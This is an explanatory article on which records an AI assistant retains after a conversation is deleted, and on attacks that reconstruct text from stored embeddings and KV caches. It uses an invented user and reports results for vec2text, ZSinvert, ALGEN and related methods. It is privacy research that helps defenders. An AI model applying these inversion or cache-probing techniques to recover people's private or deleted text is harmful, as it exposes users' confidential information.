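# Whether stored embeddings, hidden states and reasoning traces reveal deleted data

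## What is left in an AI system after a conversation is deleted?

An AI assistant is a service built around a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it. Services such as ChatGPT list a user's past conversations and let the user delete each one. Deleting a conversation removes it from the list, but by then the service has usually processed the text in other ways. It may have backed up the text, converted it into numbers so that software can search it, or extracted facts to use in later answers. Each of these steps can leave a separate record. Some records disappear within minutes, others stay until someone looks for them, and the user generally cannot tell which ones remain.

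*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on removing single items from an assistant's memory, gives several reasons why a user might delete information. She may realise that it is confidential, it may be out of date, she may not want it to affect later answers, or she may worry that an assistant with access to outside tools will pass it on.

Ana Ruiz, an invented user, has epilepsy and has not told her employer. She asks an AI assistant, "I'm Ana Ruiz. How should I tell my employer about my epilepsy?" The assistant answers, and a week later she deletes the conversation.

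### What one message leaves behind

The service stores Ana's message and the reply in a database so that she can reopen the chat. This stored chat text is the record she means to delete. The operator (the company that runs the service) also backs up the database on a schedule in case a disk fails. After she deletes the chat, a backup from the night before still contains her message. If she attached a letter from her neurologist, a copy of it may also remain, because deleting a chat does not delete a file that the user saved separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

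Many services also run each message through a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores the message for each kind of danger or misuse it was trained to detect. Ana's message might get 0.01 for violence and 0.04 for self-harm. These scores contain none of her words, but next to her account number and the time, they show that she wrote something, and a high score would reveal the subject.

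Software first splits the message into tokens, each a word or part of one, and the language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each token position, taking the earlier tokens into account. Each of these new lists is called a hidden state, or activation. If Ana's message has 15 tokens and the model has 40 layers, the model computes 600 hidden states for it, and each may be thousands of numbers long.

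As the model writes its reply, each new token draws on all the earlier ones. Each layer computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers, from each earlier token's hidden state. The key determines how relevant that token is to the new one, and the value is what the token contributes. The KV cache stores the keys and values so that the model does not recompute them for every new token. Some providers keep the cache after the reply, so that the model need not reprocess the whole conversation when Ana asks a follow-up question. OpenAI says its cache holds these numbers and not the tokens themselves.

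Many current models also write out their working before they answer, in text called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. In Ana's case, the model might write that she has epilepsy, that her employer does not know, that she may live in Spain, and that it should check whether her job involves driving. The trace can therefore contain both what Ana wrote and what the model guessed about her. She would normally not see it. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that OpenAI shows users only a summary. The full trace can still be kept after the model answers. Several of OpenAI's recent models by default receive the reasoning from earlier turns as input to later ones, so a copy must be stored between turns. According to OpenAI, that copy can be kept on its own servers or, in encrypted form, by the developer whose software called the model.

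Suppose the assistant also searches the web for Ana. It sends a query such as "duty to tell employer about epilepsy" to a search tool, and the software around the model may write a tool-call log, a record of which tool ran, when and with what input. How much of Ana's question the log keeps depends on its settings. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, a project that publishes common formats for such logs, recommends recording the tool's name but leaves the tool's input for the operator to switch on. The text of a search query is also optional, with a warning that it may be sensitive. If the operator leaves these fields off, the log contains little more than "search, 21:14", but with them on it repeats Ana's question nearly word for word. In either case, the company that runs the search tool has received the query.

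After the conversation, some assistants write a memory entry. Ana's might read "Has epilepsy; employer not informed". *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes memory as a searchable store outside the model, from which the software can fetch facts in later sessions. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) explains how entries multiply. When new messages arrive, the software fetches related memories, and the model uses both to write new ones. In the paper's example, a user named Alice mentions her new door code. The assistant writes a fact and a daily summary from her message, and a week later it writes a profile entry from the summary. Deleting Alice's message deletes none of these three entries. Similarly, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes saved memories as stored separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not automatically delete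 the memory.

Finding the right memory among thousands takes one more record, the embedding. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. A vector database stores the lists and finds those nearest to a query. Real embeddings are long: OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* gives 1,536 numbers as the default for one of its models. Three are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the embedding model turns Ana's message into (2, 1, 2), and turns a later question, "Must I disclose a health condition at work?", into (1, 2, 2). The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity:

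cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 for Ana's message and also 3 for the later question. The similarity is 8 / 9, or about 0.89. Lists that point in the same direction score 1. A recipe for lentil soup, at (−2, 2, 1), would score 0 against Ana's message, and the database would not return it.

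An embedding is a list of numbers that depends as a whole on the words that went in, and there are methods for working back from it to a text. A person reading the numbers, such as (2, 1, 2), couldn't tell that the text mentioned epilepsy. In *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, published in The Gradient, Jack Morris imagines an engineer who sees a vector database fill up with random-looking numbers and wrongly concludes that no customer text has left the company.

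How long each record lasts depends mostly on why it exists. Hidden states are a by-product of the computation, and a serving system normally overwrites them almost at once unless someone saves them, for instance to study or monitor the model. The KV cache is kept somewhat longer because reusing it saves money. Software from the chipmaker NVIDIA stores the cache after a request ends and evicts parts of it when new requests need the room. For customers who have arranged for their prompts not to be stored, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a cache that stays in memory for a set time and is deleted promptly afterwards, except with some models. In both designs, the system removes the cache because time runs out or space runs short, whether or not Ana deletes her chat. The operator deliberately keeps the chat text, memory entries and their embeddings for later use. It also keeps backups, and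 any tool-call logs and classifier scores it records, in case something goes wrong. Some services drop reasoning traces after each turn, while others carry them into later turns.

### Three meanings of "deleted"

When a service tells Ana that her conversation is deleted, it could mean one of three things. The conversation may be hidden, so that she no longer sees it and searches no longer return it. It may be erased, so that its bytes are gone from every disk and backup. Or it may be unrecoverable, so that nobody can work out what she wrote from anything the service has kept. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions and calls them logical, physical and semantic deletion.

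Hiding data takes little effort, and vector databases have a technical reason to hide embeddings rather than remove them. Many of these databases arrange embeddings in a graph that links each one to its nearest neighbours, and a search follows the links. Removing an embedding would break paths that other searches rely on, so the software marks the entry as deleted and skips it in results but leaves the embedding in the file. Engineers call this soft deletion. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can query the database for Ana's record, get nothing back, and truthfully report that result while the embedding is still stored. Assistant memory can hide data too. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the assistant refer to a fact less often but leaves the source in place. Some research systems forget old memories by ranking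 them lower, which *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls "a retrieval edit, not an erasure". The right query still brings those memories up.

An ordinary database may leave the contents of a deleted row on disk until a clean-up process reclaims the space, and old backups have to be dealt with separately. Some software even makes new copies of data as it deletes it. Ameur and colleagues read the code of mem0, an open-source memory system for assistants, and found that its delete operation writes the memory's old text to a history table.

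Suppose the operator properly deletes Ana's chat from her screen, the disks and the backups, but the embedding of her message stays in the vector database because nobody thought of it as her message. Her conversation is hidden and erased, but it is still recoverable if someone can turn the embedding back into a sentence. A derived record can therefore leave a conversation deleted in the first two senses but not the third. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) made the general point, before assistants had memories, that processed versions of a person's data may encode most of the original, perhaps by accident.

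The same problem occurs in ordinary databases. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate it with a staff table in which an employee's level determines the pay band. If someone deletes one employee's pay band but leaves the level, anybody who knows the rule can work out the missing value. Deleting the level as well prevents this, but a pattern of extra deletions can itself be a clue to what was there. In Ana's case, a surviving note that she takes an anti-seizure drug would let someone infer the deleted information in the same way. If the operator deletes every health-related memory on her account and leaves the rest, the gap is also a clue.

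Ana's doctor knows about her epilepsy and a colleague may have guessed, and no deletion by the operator can change that, so "unrecoverable" has to be defined against a baseline. Chakraborty and colleagues propose, as one target, what someone could have inferred before the data entered the system. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea by comparing an assistant that saw a secret and then deleted it with a matched one that never saw it. Any difference in what the two reveal counts against the deletion. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) uses a different definition, under which the operator's internal state and future behaviour should stop depending on the person's data, except where the data has already affected other people. If the assistant drafted an email for Ana and she sent it, the consequences of the email fall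 under that exception.

Data can also be deleted in one of the three meanings without being deleted in the others. An operator can encrypt Ana's message and every record derived from it, then later destroy the only keys. The encrypted bytes may stay on a disk for years without being erased, but nobody can read them. Ameur and colleagues note that even then, no storage scheme can reach copies that left the system before the request, or what the model's parameters already contain. Destroying the keys also does not help if Ana said the same thing in another chat that she kept.

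### Who could recover the text, and with what

Anyone who opens an unencrypted backup, memory entry, reasoning trace or detailed tool-call log can read it without decoding it.

Recovering text from an embedding normally also requires query access to the model that produced it, meaning the ability to send in a text and get its embedding back. Someone who has stolen Ana's embedding, (2, 1, 2), can use this access to test guesses about the original text. They might embed a first guess about health and work, get (1, 2, 2), and compute a similarity of 0.89. They then change the wording and try again, and a score that climbs towards 1 means their guesses are getting closer. Practical methods train a model to make these corrections. Query access to a commercial embedding model is easy to get because the provider sells it to anyone with an account.

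Recovering text from hidden states or KV caches usually requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that define the model. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three attacks. One uses the weights to calculate the input from the cache. Another runs a local copy of the model on candidate texts until one produces a matching cache. The third loads the stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction to repeat the previous content. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, anyone with the hardware can carry out these attacks. The weights of a closed model are secret, so recovering the text is much harder for someone who steals a cache than for the company it came from.

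The people who might try start from different places.

| Who | How they come to hold a record | What they can use besides the record |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Runs the storage | Encryption keys and query access; also the weights, if it built the model or runs an open one |
| An insider, such as a database administrator or a cloud host's employee | Copies the raw files, bypassing the interface that logs requests | Whatever the job gives access to, sometimes including keys |
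| A thief | Steals a laptop, or finds an old backup or badly configured cloud storage | Query access that anyone can buy; weights only of open models |
| A vendor of search, logging or vector storage | Receives records from the operator in the normal course of business | Much the same as the thief, without having to steal anything |
| A court | Orders the operator to hand records over, or has a server seized | Experts, and whatever keys or assistance the order covers |

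These people differ least in what they can recover when the record is an embedding, because none of them needs secret weights to work on it. The vendor's position tends to get too little attention. An operator may send a vector database company only embeddings to avoid sharing text, but this protects Ana only to the extent that embeddings are hard to convert back into text.

Someone can also learn about Ana's deleted conversation in two ways without direct access to stored data. A provider's cache makes repeated prompts cheaper and faster, so someone whose requests share a cache with Ana's can submit likely prompts and check for a cache match, which indicates that the system recently processed the same text. OpenAI lets developers keep separate caches for separate customers partly to prevent this. If a memory entry has survived, anyone who finds Ana's laptop unlocked can also ask the assistant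 what it remembers about her.

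## How can a sentence embedding be turned back into text?

Anyone with query access to an embedding model could, in principle, recover a text by embedding every possible text until one gives the stored numbers. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, dismissed this as infeasible because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the text. For 32 tokens (about 25 words) and a vocabulary of some 32,000 tokens, there are roughly 10¹⁴⁴ candidates. For embedding inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its embedding, researchers therefore usually train a model on pairs of texts and embeddings. These pairs are easy to make by sending public text to the embedding model and saving the output. The trained model learns which words tend to go with which numbers, and the attacker then runs it on a stolen embedding.

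### From loose words to plausible sentences

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover which words a sentence contained, but not their order. They embedded 200,000 sentences from books and trained a network to predict the words from each embedding. The simplest version predicts separately whether each word in the vocabulary is in the sentence. On embeddings from BERT, a widely used language model, about 90% of the words it predicted were in the sentence, but it found only 37% of the sentence's words. Another version predicts words one at a time, based partly on those it has already predicted, and it scored about 60% on both measures. Training it on Wikipedia instead of books lowered both figures only to about 55%, so an attacker does not need training text of the same kind as the stolen text.

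Song and Raghunathan also tested an attacker who has the embedding model's weights. This attacker can search directly for words that reproduce the embedding, but on BERT the search recovered fewer than 1% of the words. They suggest that the upper layers of a deep model represent meaning more than wording, so the search finds synonyms and related words. The search recovered about half the words after they trained a function to convert the embedding into one from the model's lowest layer. Even then, on BERT, the attacker with the weights did worse than the one who could only query the model.

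A set of words can also reveal less than these percentages suggest. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, ran both versions on five other embedding models and recovered mostly words like "the", "to" and "my". The attacks recovered less than 3% of names, such as those of people and places. The set also lacks word order, so, as Li and colleagues point out, a reader can't tell from "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" who likes whom.

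Their own method generates whole sentences with a decoder, a language model that produces text one token at a time. The embedding takes the place of the first token, and the decoder is trained to continue from it with the original sentence. The results read well and are close in meaning to the originals. Given the embedding of a chat message from an environmental activist who loves plants and hiking, one decoder produced, "I love plants and have a love for hiking."

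The method was worse at recovering details. Depending on the embedding model, it recovered 28% to 56% of the names in casual chat and 15% to 18% of those in sentences from Wikipedia. For a question about the population of Fresno in 2010, it missed the city's name seven times out of ten, mostly producing a question about "the city" instead. From Ana's message, the decoder might write, "How do I tell my boss about my illness?" That reveals the subject but not her name or diagnosis, and a reader cannot tell which details to trust. The decoder never compares the embedding of its own sentence with the stolen one, so it cannot find its mistakes.

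### Guess, check and correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built a method around that comparison and called it vec2text. It treats inversion as a search for the text that best fits the stolen embedding:

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e), over all texts x

Here e is the stolen embedding, φ(x) is the embedding of a candidate text x, and x̂ is the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to e. If the similarity reaches 1, the attacker can assume x̂ is the original text, provided that different texts rarely share an embedding.

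Vec2text searches for x̂ with two trained models, an inverter that makes the first guess and a corrector that revises it. Both start as copies of T5-base, an open language model with about 220 million parameters. T5 takes a sequence of token vectors as input, but an embedding is a single vector, so a small network first expands it into 16 vectors, from which the inverter generates text. On 32-token passages from Wikipedia, this first guess shared about two thirds of its tokens with the original but never matched it exactly.

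The attacker next sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its embedding, ê. For those Wikipedia passages, the average similarity between ê and e was 0.91. The attacker can tell from this difference that the guess is wrong. If a wrong guess had the same embedding as the original text, the attacker could not choose between the two, as Morris notes in The Gradient.

The corrector takes four inputs: the stolen embedding e, the guess's embedding ê, the difference e − ê, and the words of the guess. In the earlier example, Ana's stolen embedding is (2, 1, 2) and the guess about health and work has the embedding (1, 2, 2). The difference is (1, −1, 0), so the guess's first number is too low, its second is too high and its third is right. The corrector was trained on millions of wrong guesses, each paired with the right text, and learned which changes of wording go with which differences.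 The researchers made this training data by running the inverter over their training texts and saving its guesses.

As in the inverter, small networks expand each of the three vectors into 16, so with a 32-token guess the corrector processes 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 positions. It writes a complete new text rather than patching individual words, and the attacker embeds this text and feeds it back in. The corrector is trained only to get from a guess to the original in a single step, but it also works when the attacker applies it repeatedly.

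Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. Round 1 is the inverter's guess, and later rounds are corrections.

| Round | Date of birth | Town | Description | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
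| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The name was right from the start. The first correction fixed the year and the profession, the next fixed the day and the town, and the last only added the missing comma after "August". Round 2 already has a similarity of 0.99 despite the wrong day and town, so an attacker who stopped there would have a convincing sentence with two false facts.

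The correction process can also get stuck if it follows only one candidate text. Vec2text therefore offers a beam search, which keeps several candidates at once. With eight candidates, the corrector proposes eight new versions of each. The attacker embeds all 64, keeps the eight different texts closest to e, and repeats. The public vec2text code page gives an example using the sentence "Jack Morris is a PhD student at Cornell Tech in New York City", embedded with OpenAI's ada-002. The first guess drops "Jack" and changes Cornell Tech to Cornell University. Twenty rounds with one candidate restore "Jack" but describe him as studying "in tech at Cornell University". Twenty rounds with four candidates recover the sentence exactly.

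Much of this success comes from checking the guesses. In a separate test, Morris and colleagues trained a corrector that never receives the embedding of its latest guess. After 50 rounds with one candidate, it recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly, against 52.0% for the normal corrector. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. Vec2text recovered 50.0% of texts in 20 rounds when it started from random tokens, compared with 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess. An attacker therefore needs access to the embedding model, but not a good first guess.

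That access is cheap. The widest and longest search in the paper uses eight candidates and 50 rounds, which takes up to 64 × 50 = 3,200 queries for each stolen embedding. For a 32-token text, that is about 100,000 tokens, which cost one cent at the 2023 price quoted in the paper. Embedding five million training texts of 70 tokens each cost $35, and the slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors. As Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) point out in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, the attacker has to repeat the training for each embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a later method that needs no such training. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the original design to newer commercial embeddings.

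### What vec2text recovered in 2023

Morris and colleagues used vec2text to attack two embedding models. GTR-base is an open model for text search whose embeddings have 768 numbers, and ada-002 is a commercial OpenAI model whose embeddings have 1,536. They tested GTR-base on Wikipedia passages and ada-002 on passages from web pages. Each set of test passages came from the same collection as the training texts, but vec2text had not trained on them. The table gives the share of texts that vec2text recovered exactly.

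| Embedding model | Average length | First guess | 50 rounds, one candidate | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 0.0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| ada-002 | 32 tokens | 0.0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| ada-002 | 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The 92.0% and 60.9% tests used different texts as well as different embedding models, so the gap between them does not show that OpenAI's embeddings are safer. The drop from 60.9% to 8.0% is easier to interpret because the embedding model and the source of the texts were the same. The main change was the length of the texts, although the researchers also trained a separate version of vec2text for the longer ones. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tests in the top and bottom rows and got 94.0% and 8.1%, but could not check the 60.9% because the model used for that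 test was never public.

Exact match is a strict measure, since one missing comma counts as a failure. Token F1 is more lenient and scores the overlap between the tokens of the two texts from 0 to 100. It was 84 for the 81-token passages, so the failures typically still contained most of the original. A reconstruction with the wrong punctuation can still reveal whether Ana has epilepsy.

Vec2text also worked on kinds of text it had not been trained on, although length again made a large difference. It exactly recovered 66% of Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens, about the length of Ana's message. On news articles of 128 tokens, token F1 fell to about 52.

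The test closest to Ana's case used clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Its publishers had removed the patients' names, so Morris and colleagues used a version in which other researchers had inserted invented ones. They picked notes with at least one name, cut them to 32 tokens and embedded them with GTR-base. Vec2text recovered 89.2% of the full names and 26.0% of the notes exactly. Its first guesses contained only 10.8% of the full names, so it recovered most of them during the corrections. Because the names were invented, vec2text could not have learned from its training data which patient a note was about.

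Even an inaccurate reconstruction could be revealing. In a note about a baby on a ventilator, vec2text changed the surname from Arntson to Arpson and shuffled some abbreviations, but kept the first name and the fact that the infant was intubated. Across the notes, it did best on general words such as "arrived" and worst on detailed medical terms such as "hypoxic". The notes were short extracts chosen because they contain a name, so these results do not show how often a name could be recovered from the embedding of a full page.

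### Does an embedding have room for the text?

It may seem odd that a list of numbers designed for measuring similarity can be enough to reconstruct a sentence word for word. A rough calculation shows that space, at least, is not the obstacle. One bit is enough to record a choice between two options, and picking one option out of N takes log₂ N bits. T5 has a vocabulary of 32,128 tokens by default, according to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and GTR uses the same vocabulary, as *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) explains. The calculation for a 32-token text is then:

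- one token: log₂ 32,128 ≈ 14.97 bits
- 32 tokens: 32 × 14.97 ≈ 479 bits
- one GTR-base embedding: 768 numbers × 16 bits = 12,288 bits

The embedding has more than 25 times the space needed to store the text. If the database stores each number with 32 bits instead of 16, that space doubles to 24,576 bits. An ordinary sentence also needs fewer than 479 bits, because that figure allows for every possible sequence of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. In real text, one word often makes the next easy to predict, and a predictable word takes fewer bits to record.

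Some room is necessary. Suppose an embedding had only 25 numbers of 16 bits, or 400 bits in all. There would then be fewer possible embeddings than 32-token sequences, so some sequences would have to share an embedding, and no method could tell which of them was the original. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, express the limit as a formula:

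maximum number of tokens = (numbers in the vector × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size)

A GTR-base embedding stored as 16-bit numbers has 12,288 bits. At 14.97 bits per token, that is enough for about 820 tokens. Many embedding models accept texts of several thousand tokens, which can be too long for the embedding to encode in full.

An embedding can have enough room to store a text's wording and still not record it. For example, a very simple model might give each word a fixed list of numbers and average the lists. "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" would then get the same embedding, and storing it with more digits would not help, because averaging discards the word order. GTR-base also averages, but only after its layers have computed a hidden state for each token that depends on the other words and their positions, so the two sentences can get different embeddings.

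Researchers have disagreed about how much this kind of loss matters. Li and colleagues argued that averaging makes it impossible to reverse an embedding model perfectly, since different texts can share an embedding. Morris and colleagues accepted that such collisions can occur, and cited earlier work that found texts with similar embeddings and no words in common. But they found no sign that collisions hindered vec2text, and its 92.0% exact-match rate would be hard to explain if ordinary short passages often collided. Both positions can be right, because a model can give some possible texts the same embedding and still separate nearly all the texts people actually write.

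Kuratov and colleagues measured how much of the theoretical capacity a language model can use under favourable conditions. They adjusted a single input vector separately for each text until the model could reproduce the text with at least 99% of the tokens correct. For a small Llama model from Meta, the theoretical maximum is 1,931 tokens, but the longest book passages it reproduced had 512. With random words the limit was 316 tokens, because the model could not predict any of them and all the information had to come from the vector. These vectors were optimised only to store text. A sentence embedding comes from a model trained to place similar texts close together, so that model learns to treat "my boss" and "my employer" as nearly the same, and the embedding may well use less of its capacity for exact wording.

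The wording may also be preserved only in very small differences between embeddings. In the Nabo Gass example, the guess with the wrong day and town and the guess that lacked only a comma had the same score to two decimal places, 0.99. Some proposed defences add noise to the embedding's numbers or round them to blur such differences.

Finally, the attacker has to find the right text among all the possible ones. Encoding each 81-token passage with T5's vocabulary would take about 1,213 bits, and an ada-002 embedding has about 20 times as many (24,576), even with 16-bit numbers. Vec2text still recovered only 8.0% of the passages exactly, although the embeddings of its reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.99 to the stolen ones. We can't tell from this result whether ada-002 had discarded the missing details or vec2text failed to find them.

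Vec2text recovered 40.6% of the passages from their GTR-base embeddings with one candidate per round, and 92.0% with several. The embeddings were the same in both tests, so the narrower search missed the full wording of at least half of the passages even though it was recoverable. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a text can't be recovered from its embedding, and anyone who still has the embedding can try again with a wider search or a better method.

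## How much text do stored embeddings reveal in practice?

Vec2text reached its 92% exact-match rate on Wikipedia passages embedded with an open model, using up to 50 rounds of correction. An assistant's database is more likely to hold users' questions, embedded with a commercial model. Elaasar and Lopes tested texts closer to such questions. They trained vec2text separately for three embedding models: GTR-base, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and Mistral's mistral-embed. Training for the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

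They tested 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. Ana's message has 62 characters. The attack made at most five corrections and followed a single candidate. The table gives the share of texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stripping whitespace.

| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
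| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The 47.4% is for health texts that Elaasar and Lopes picked from a public collection of instructions by searching for 15 words such as "symptom", "disease" and "doctor". The texts are not patient records, and some follow stock patterns like "What are the symptoms of", which may make them easier to reconstruct. Ana's message contains none of the 15 words, so the 24.5% for general instructions is probably the better guide to her case. Familiar wording also seems to help the attacker. When a language model reworded each general instruction while keeping its meaning, the attack did worse on the new version for all three embedding models.

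Elaasar and Lopes also trained each attack only once, so they could not say how much the figures would change with another random starting point. They did not test how much a language model gets right without the embedding, just by guessing common phrases. Guessing could hardly reproduce nearly half of the health texts exactly, but it might explain part of the high similarity scores they report for all kinds of prose. They also did not count the names, numbers or diagnoses in the reconstructions, so readers cannot tell whether a reconstruction that failed to match had the wrong punctuation or the wrong disease.

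The results also don't show that GTR-base is the safest of the three models, because the 92% result came from GTR-base too. The attack in that case used a wider search and was tested on the kind of text it had been trained on.

Seputis and Langerak found another reason such figures may be too low. The published vec2text model for ada-002, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts, while the unpublished version trained on 32-token texts recovered 60.9%. Elaasar and Lopes also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on much shorter texts, so an attacker who trained on short messages might do better.

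Text can be recovered from an embedding even when it doesn't make sense. Seputis and Langerak took passwords from a 2015 leak, 1,000 at each of three strengths, embedded each one separately, and tried to recover them with the published vec2text models. From ada-002 embeddings, the attack recovered 36% of easy passwords such as "mafia4", 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones, despite no training on passwords. From GTR-base embeddings, it recovered none. The researchers could not explain the difference, but suggest that the GTR-base version of the attack had too little training data. The test does not show how well the attack would recover a password from a longer message.

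### What later attacks need

Vec2text needs millions of texts paired with their embeddings, and it must query the embedding model throughout the attack. Later methods avoid one or more of these requirements but are usually somewhat less accurate.

Several of the studies score reconstructions with ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, whether or not the words are next to each other:

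ROUGE-L = 100 × 2 × (shared words in order) / (words in original + words in reconstruction)

A reconstruction with a low ROUGE-L score can still be harmful. Ana's message has 12 words. "How do I tell my boss about my illness?" has 9 words, 6 of which match hers in order, so it scores 100 × (2 × 6) / (12 + 9), or 57. "Ana Ruiz has epilepsy" has 4 words, 3 of which match, so it scores only 100 × (2 × 3) / (12 + 4), or 38, even though it reveals her name and diagnosis.

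ZSinvert, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does not need separate training for each embedding model. A general language model writes a text, and the method keeps the continuations whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The language model then rewrites the best draft, again guided by similarity. An attacker can use the same procedure on any embedding model that accepts queries. ZSinvert's token F1 was between 50 and 60. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on public emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. A language model used as a judge rated 82% to 92% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original. This test is lenient, because a reconstruction that gets only the general topic right can count as much as one that reveals an account number.

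If a company runs a private embedding model, an outsider may be unable to query it at all. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, show what an attacker can do with up to 1,000 leaked pairs instead. They first train a decoder to turn embeddings from their own model into sentences, using 150,000 public texts. They then calculate a matrix W that converts the victim's embeddings into their own model's format:

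E_V × W ≈ E_A

Each row of E_V is the victim's embedding of a leaked text, and the same row of E_A is the attacker's embedding of that text. A single least-squares calculation finds the W with the smallest total squared error. The attacker then multiplies every other stolen embedding by W and passes the result to the decoder.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN's ROUGE-L was between 38 and 46, depending on the victim's model. The decoder scored only 54 even on embeddings from the attacker's own model, so a better decoder would probably improve the attack. Scores fell to between 15 and 22 on a different kind of text from the decoder's training data. Chen and colleagues also report partial success with a single leaked pair, but the score of about 10 is barely above the 7 they got from random numbers. *Embedding Inference Attack* lists ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, but the calculation also needs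 the matching texts. Someone who had used the service could supply a few that they had written themselves.

*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) collects the pairs during the attack. A small language model proposes the next token of a sentence, and the attacker's own embedding model turns each partial sentence into an embedding. A matrix like ALGEN's converts these embeddings so that the attacker can compare them with the stolen one. The attacker sends only the most promising sentences to the victim's model, and each embedding it returns provides a new pair for improving the matrix. The attack uses about 2,180 queries per text and needs no training. It produced "This is a BACnet protocol, used in building automation systems" from a passage about BACnet, a communication standard for buildings.

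Zero2Text had a ROUGE-L of about 26 on web passages embedded with two OpenAI models. It beat ALGEN and vec2text in the paper's tests, but Kim and colleagues trained those two attacks on only 1,000 pairs from a different kind of text, whereas vec2text normally trains on millions. The comparison shows which attack works best when data is scarce, but it is weak evidence of how much a well-prepared attacker could recover.

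An attack that makes thousands of queries might run into a provider's usage limits. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes an attack that makes no queries after training. A model starts with 32 blanks and predicts all their tokens at once, using the stolen embedding at every layer. It repeats this several times so that later predictions can draw on earlier ones. The attacker has to train the model again for each embedding model, using two million texts and their embeddings.

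In a web post about the method, Xiao reports that it gets 81.3% of tokens right. The revised paper says that this figure comes from the training data and may not hold for new texts. The paper's best exact-match rate is 13.1%. Xiao attributes the gap between this method and vec2text to the model never embedding its own guess to check whether it matches the original embedding. The paper also tests a language model without the embedding, a comparison that Elaasar and Lopes lacked. That model got 2.1% of tokens right.

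All these attacks need either paired examples or query access. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs neither. The attacker has a large collection of embeddings from an unknown model, and a different model to experiment with. The method, vec2vec, translates the unknown model's embeddings into the known model's format. It relies on different models arranging texts in similar ways. If "epilepsy" is close to "seizure" and far from "lentil soup" in one model, the same is probably true in another, even though the numbers in the embeddings are different.

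Vec2vec trains its translator on embeddings that the two models produced from different texts. It also trains a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and trains the translator to produce embeddings that this network classifies as real. The training penalises the translator if an embedding changes when translated to the other model's format and back, or if embeddings that were close together end up far apart. The attacker can then run ZSinvert on the translated embeddings.

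With the best combination of models, this revealed some information about 80% of the emails in a sample of 50, as judged by a language model. But the translator needs a lot of data. In one test, 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model worked nearly as well as a million, but 10,000 were almost useless. Someone who stole only Ana's memory entries would have too few embeddings, while a copy of the operator's whole database might contain enough.

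| Attack | Paired examples needed beforehand | Queries during the attack | Training for each embedding model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Millions | Up to 3,200 per text | Yes | 92% exact match on 32-token passages |
| ZSinvert | None | Yes | No | Token F1 of 50 to 60 |
| ALGEN | Up to 1,000 | None | One calculation | ROUGE-L of 38 to 46 |
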